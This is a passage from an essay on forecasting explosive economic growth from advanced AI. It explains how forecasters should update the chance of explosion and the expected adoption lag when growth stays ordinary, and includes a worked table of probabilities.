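A forecaster can easily lower c by accident. Suppose they start with a 30% chance of AI, a c of 1/3 and a 10% chance of explosive growth. After seeing new AI systems, they double the chance of AI to 60%. If they keep the chance of explosive growth at 10% because growth hasn't changed, c has to fall to 1/6, although they have learned nothing about what advanced AI does to an economy. It makes more sense to keep c at 1/3 and raise the chance of explosive growth to 20%.

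Ordinary growth would be evidence about c or the lag only if a higher c or a shorter lag implied faster growth by now. Neither does for AI that meets Cotra's definition, because there is no good evidence that such AI exists yet. The effect of today's weaker systems would also be hard to see in growth data. If AI does 1% of the economy's work and saves 30% of the cost of that work, output rises by about 0.3%. Spread over three years, that adds only a tenth of a percentage point to annual growth.

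Slow growth is better evidence about the near future than about later decades. After looking at Nordhaus's tests, Davidson lowered his probability of explosive growth by 2040 but barely changed it for 2050–2100. Some people have argued to Kokotajlo that transformative AI must be more than five years away, because otherwise AI would already be having massive economic effects. That follows only if weaker AI spreads widely before transformative AI arrives.

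Once AI that meets the definition exists, ordinary growth will start to count as evidence. The next table shows what a forecaster who starts with a c of 1/3 should believe if growth still hasn't exploded. It assumes that, if growth does explode, the total lag is 2, 10 or 30 years, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%.

| Years since the capability date | Chance that growth will still explode | Average total lag if it does |
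|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 13 years |
| 5 | 27% | 17 years |
| 15 | 11% | 30 years |

As time passes without an explosion, the chance of one falls and the expected lag grows, so growth figures can't separate the two, but figures on AI use could. If firms had access to cheap AI that could do most jobs but gave it hardly any work, a long lag would better explain the missing explosion. If AI were doing most of the work and growth stayed at 3% for years, the forecaster should lower c instead. For now, neither c nor the expected lag needs to change much.
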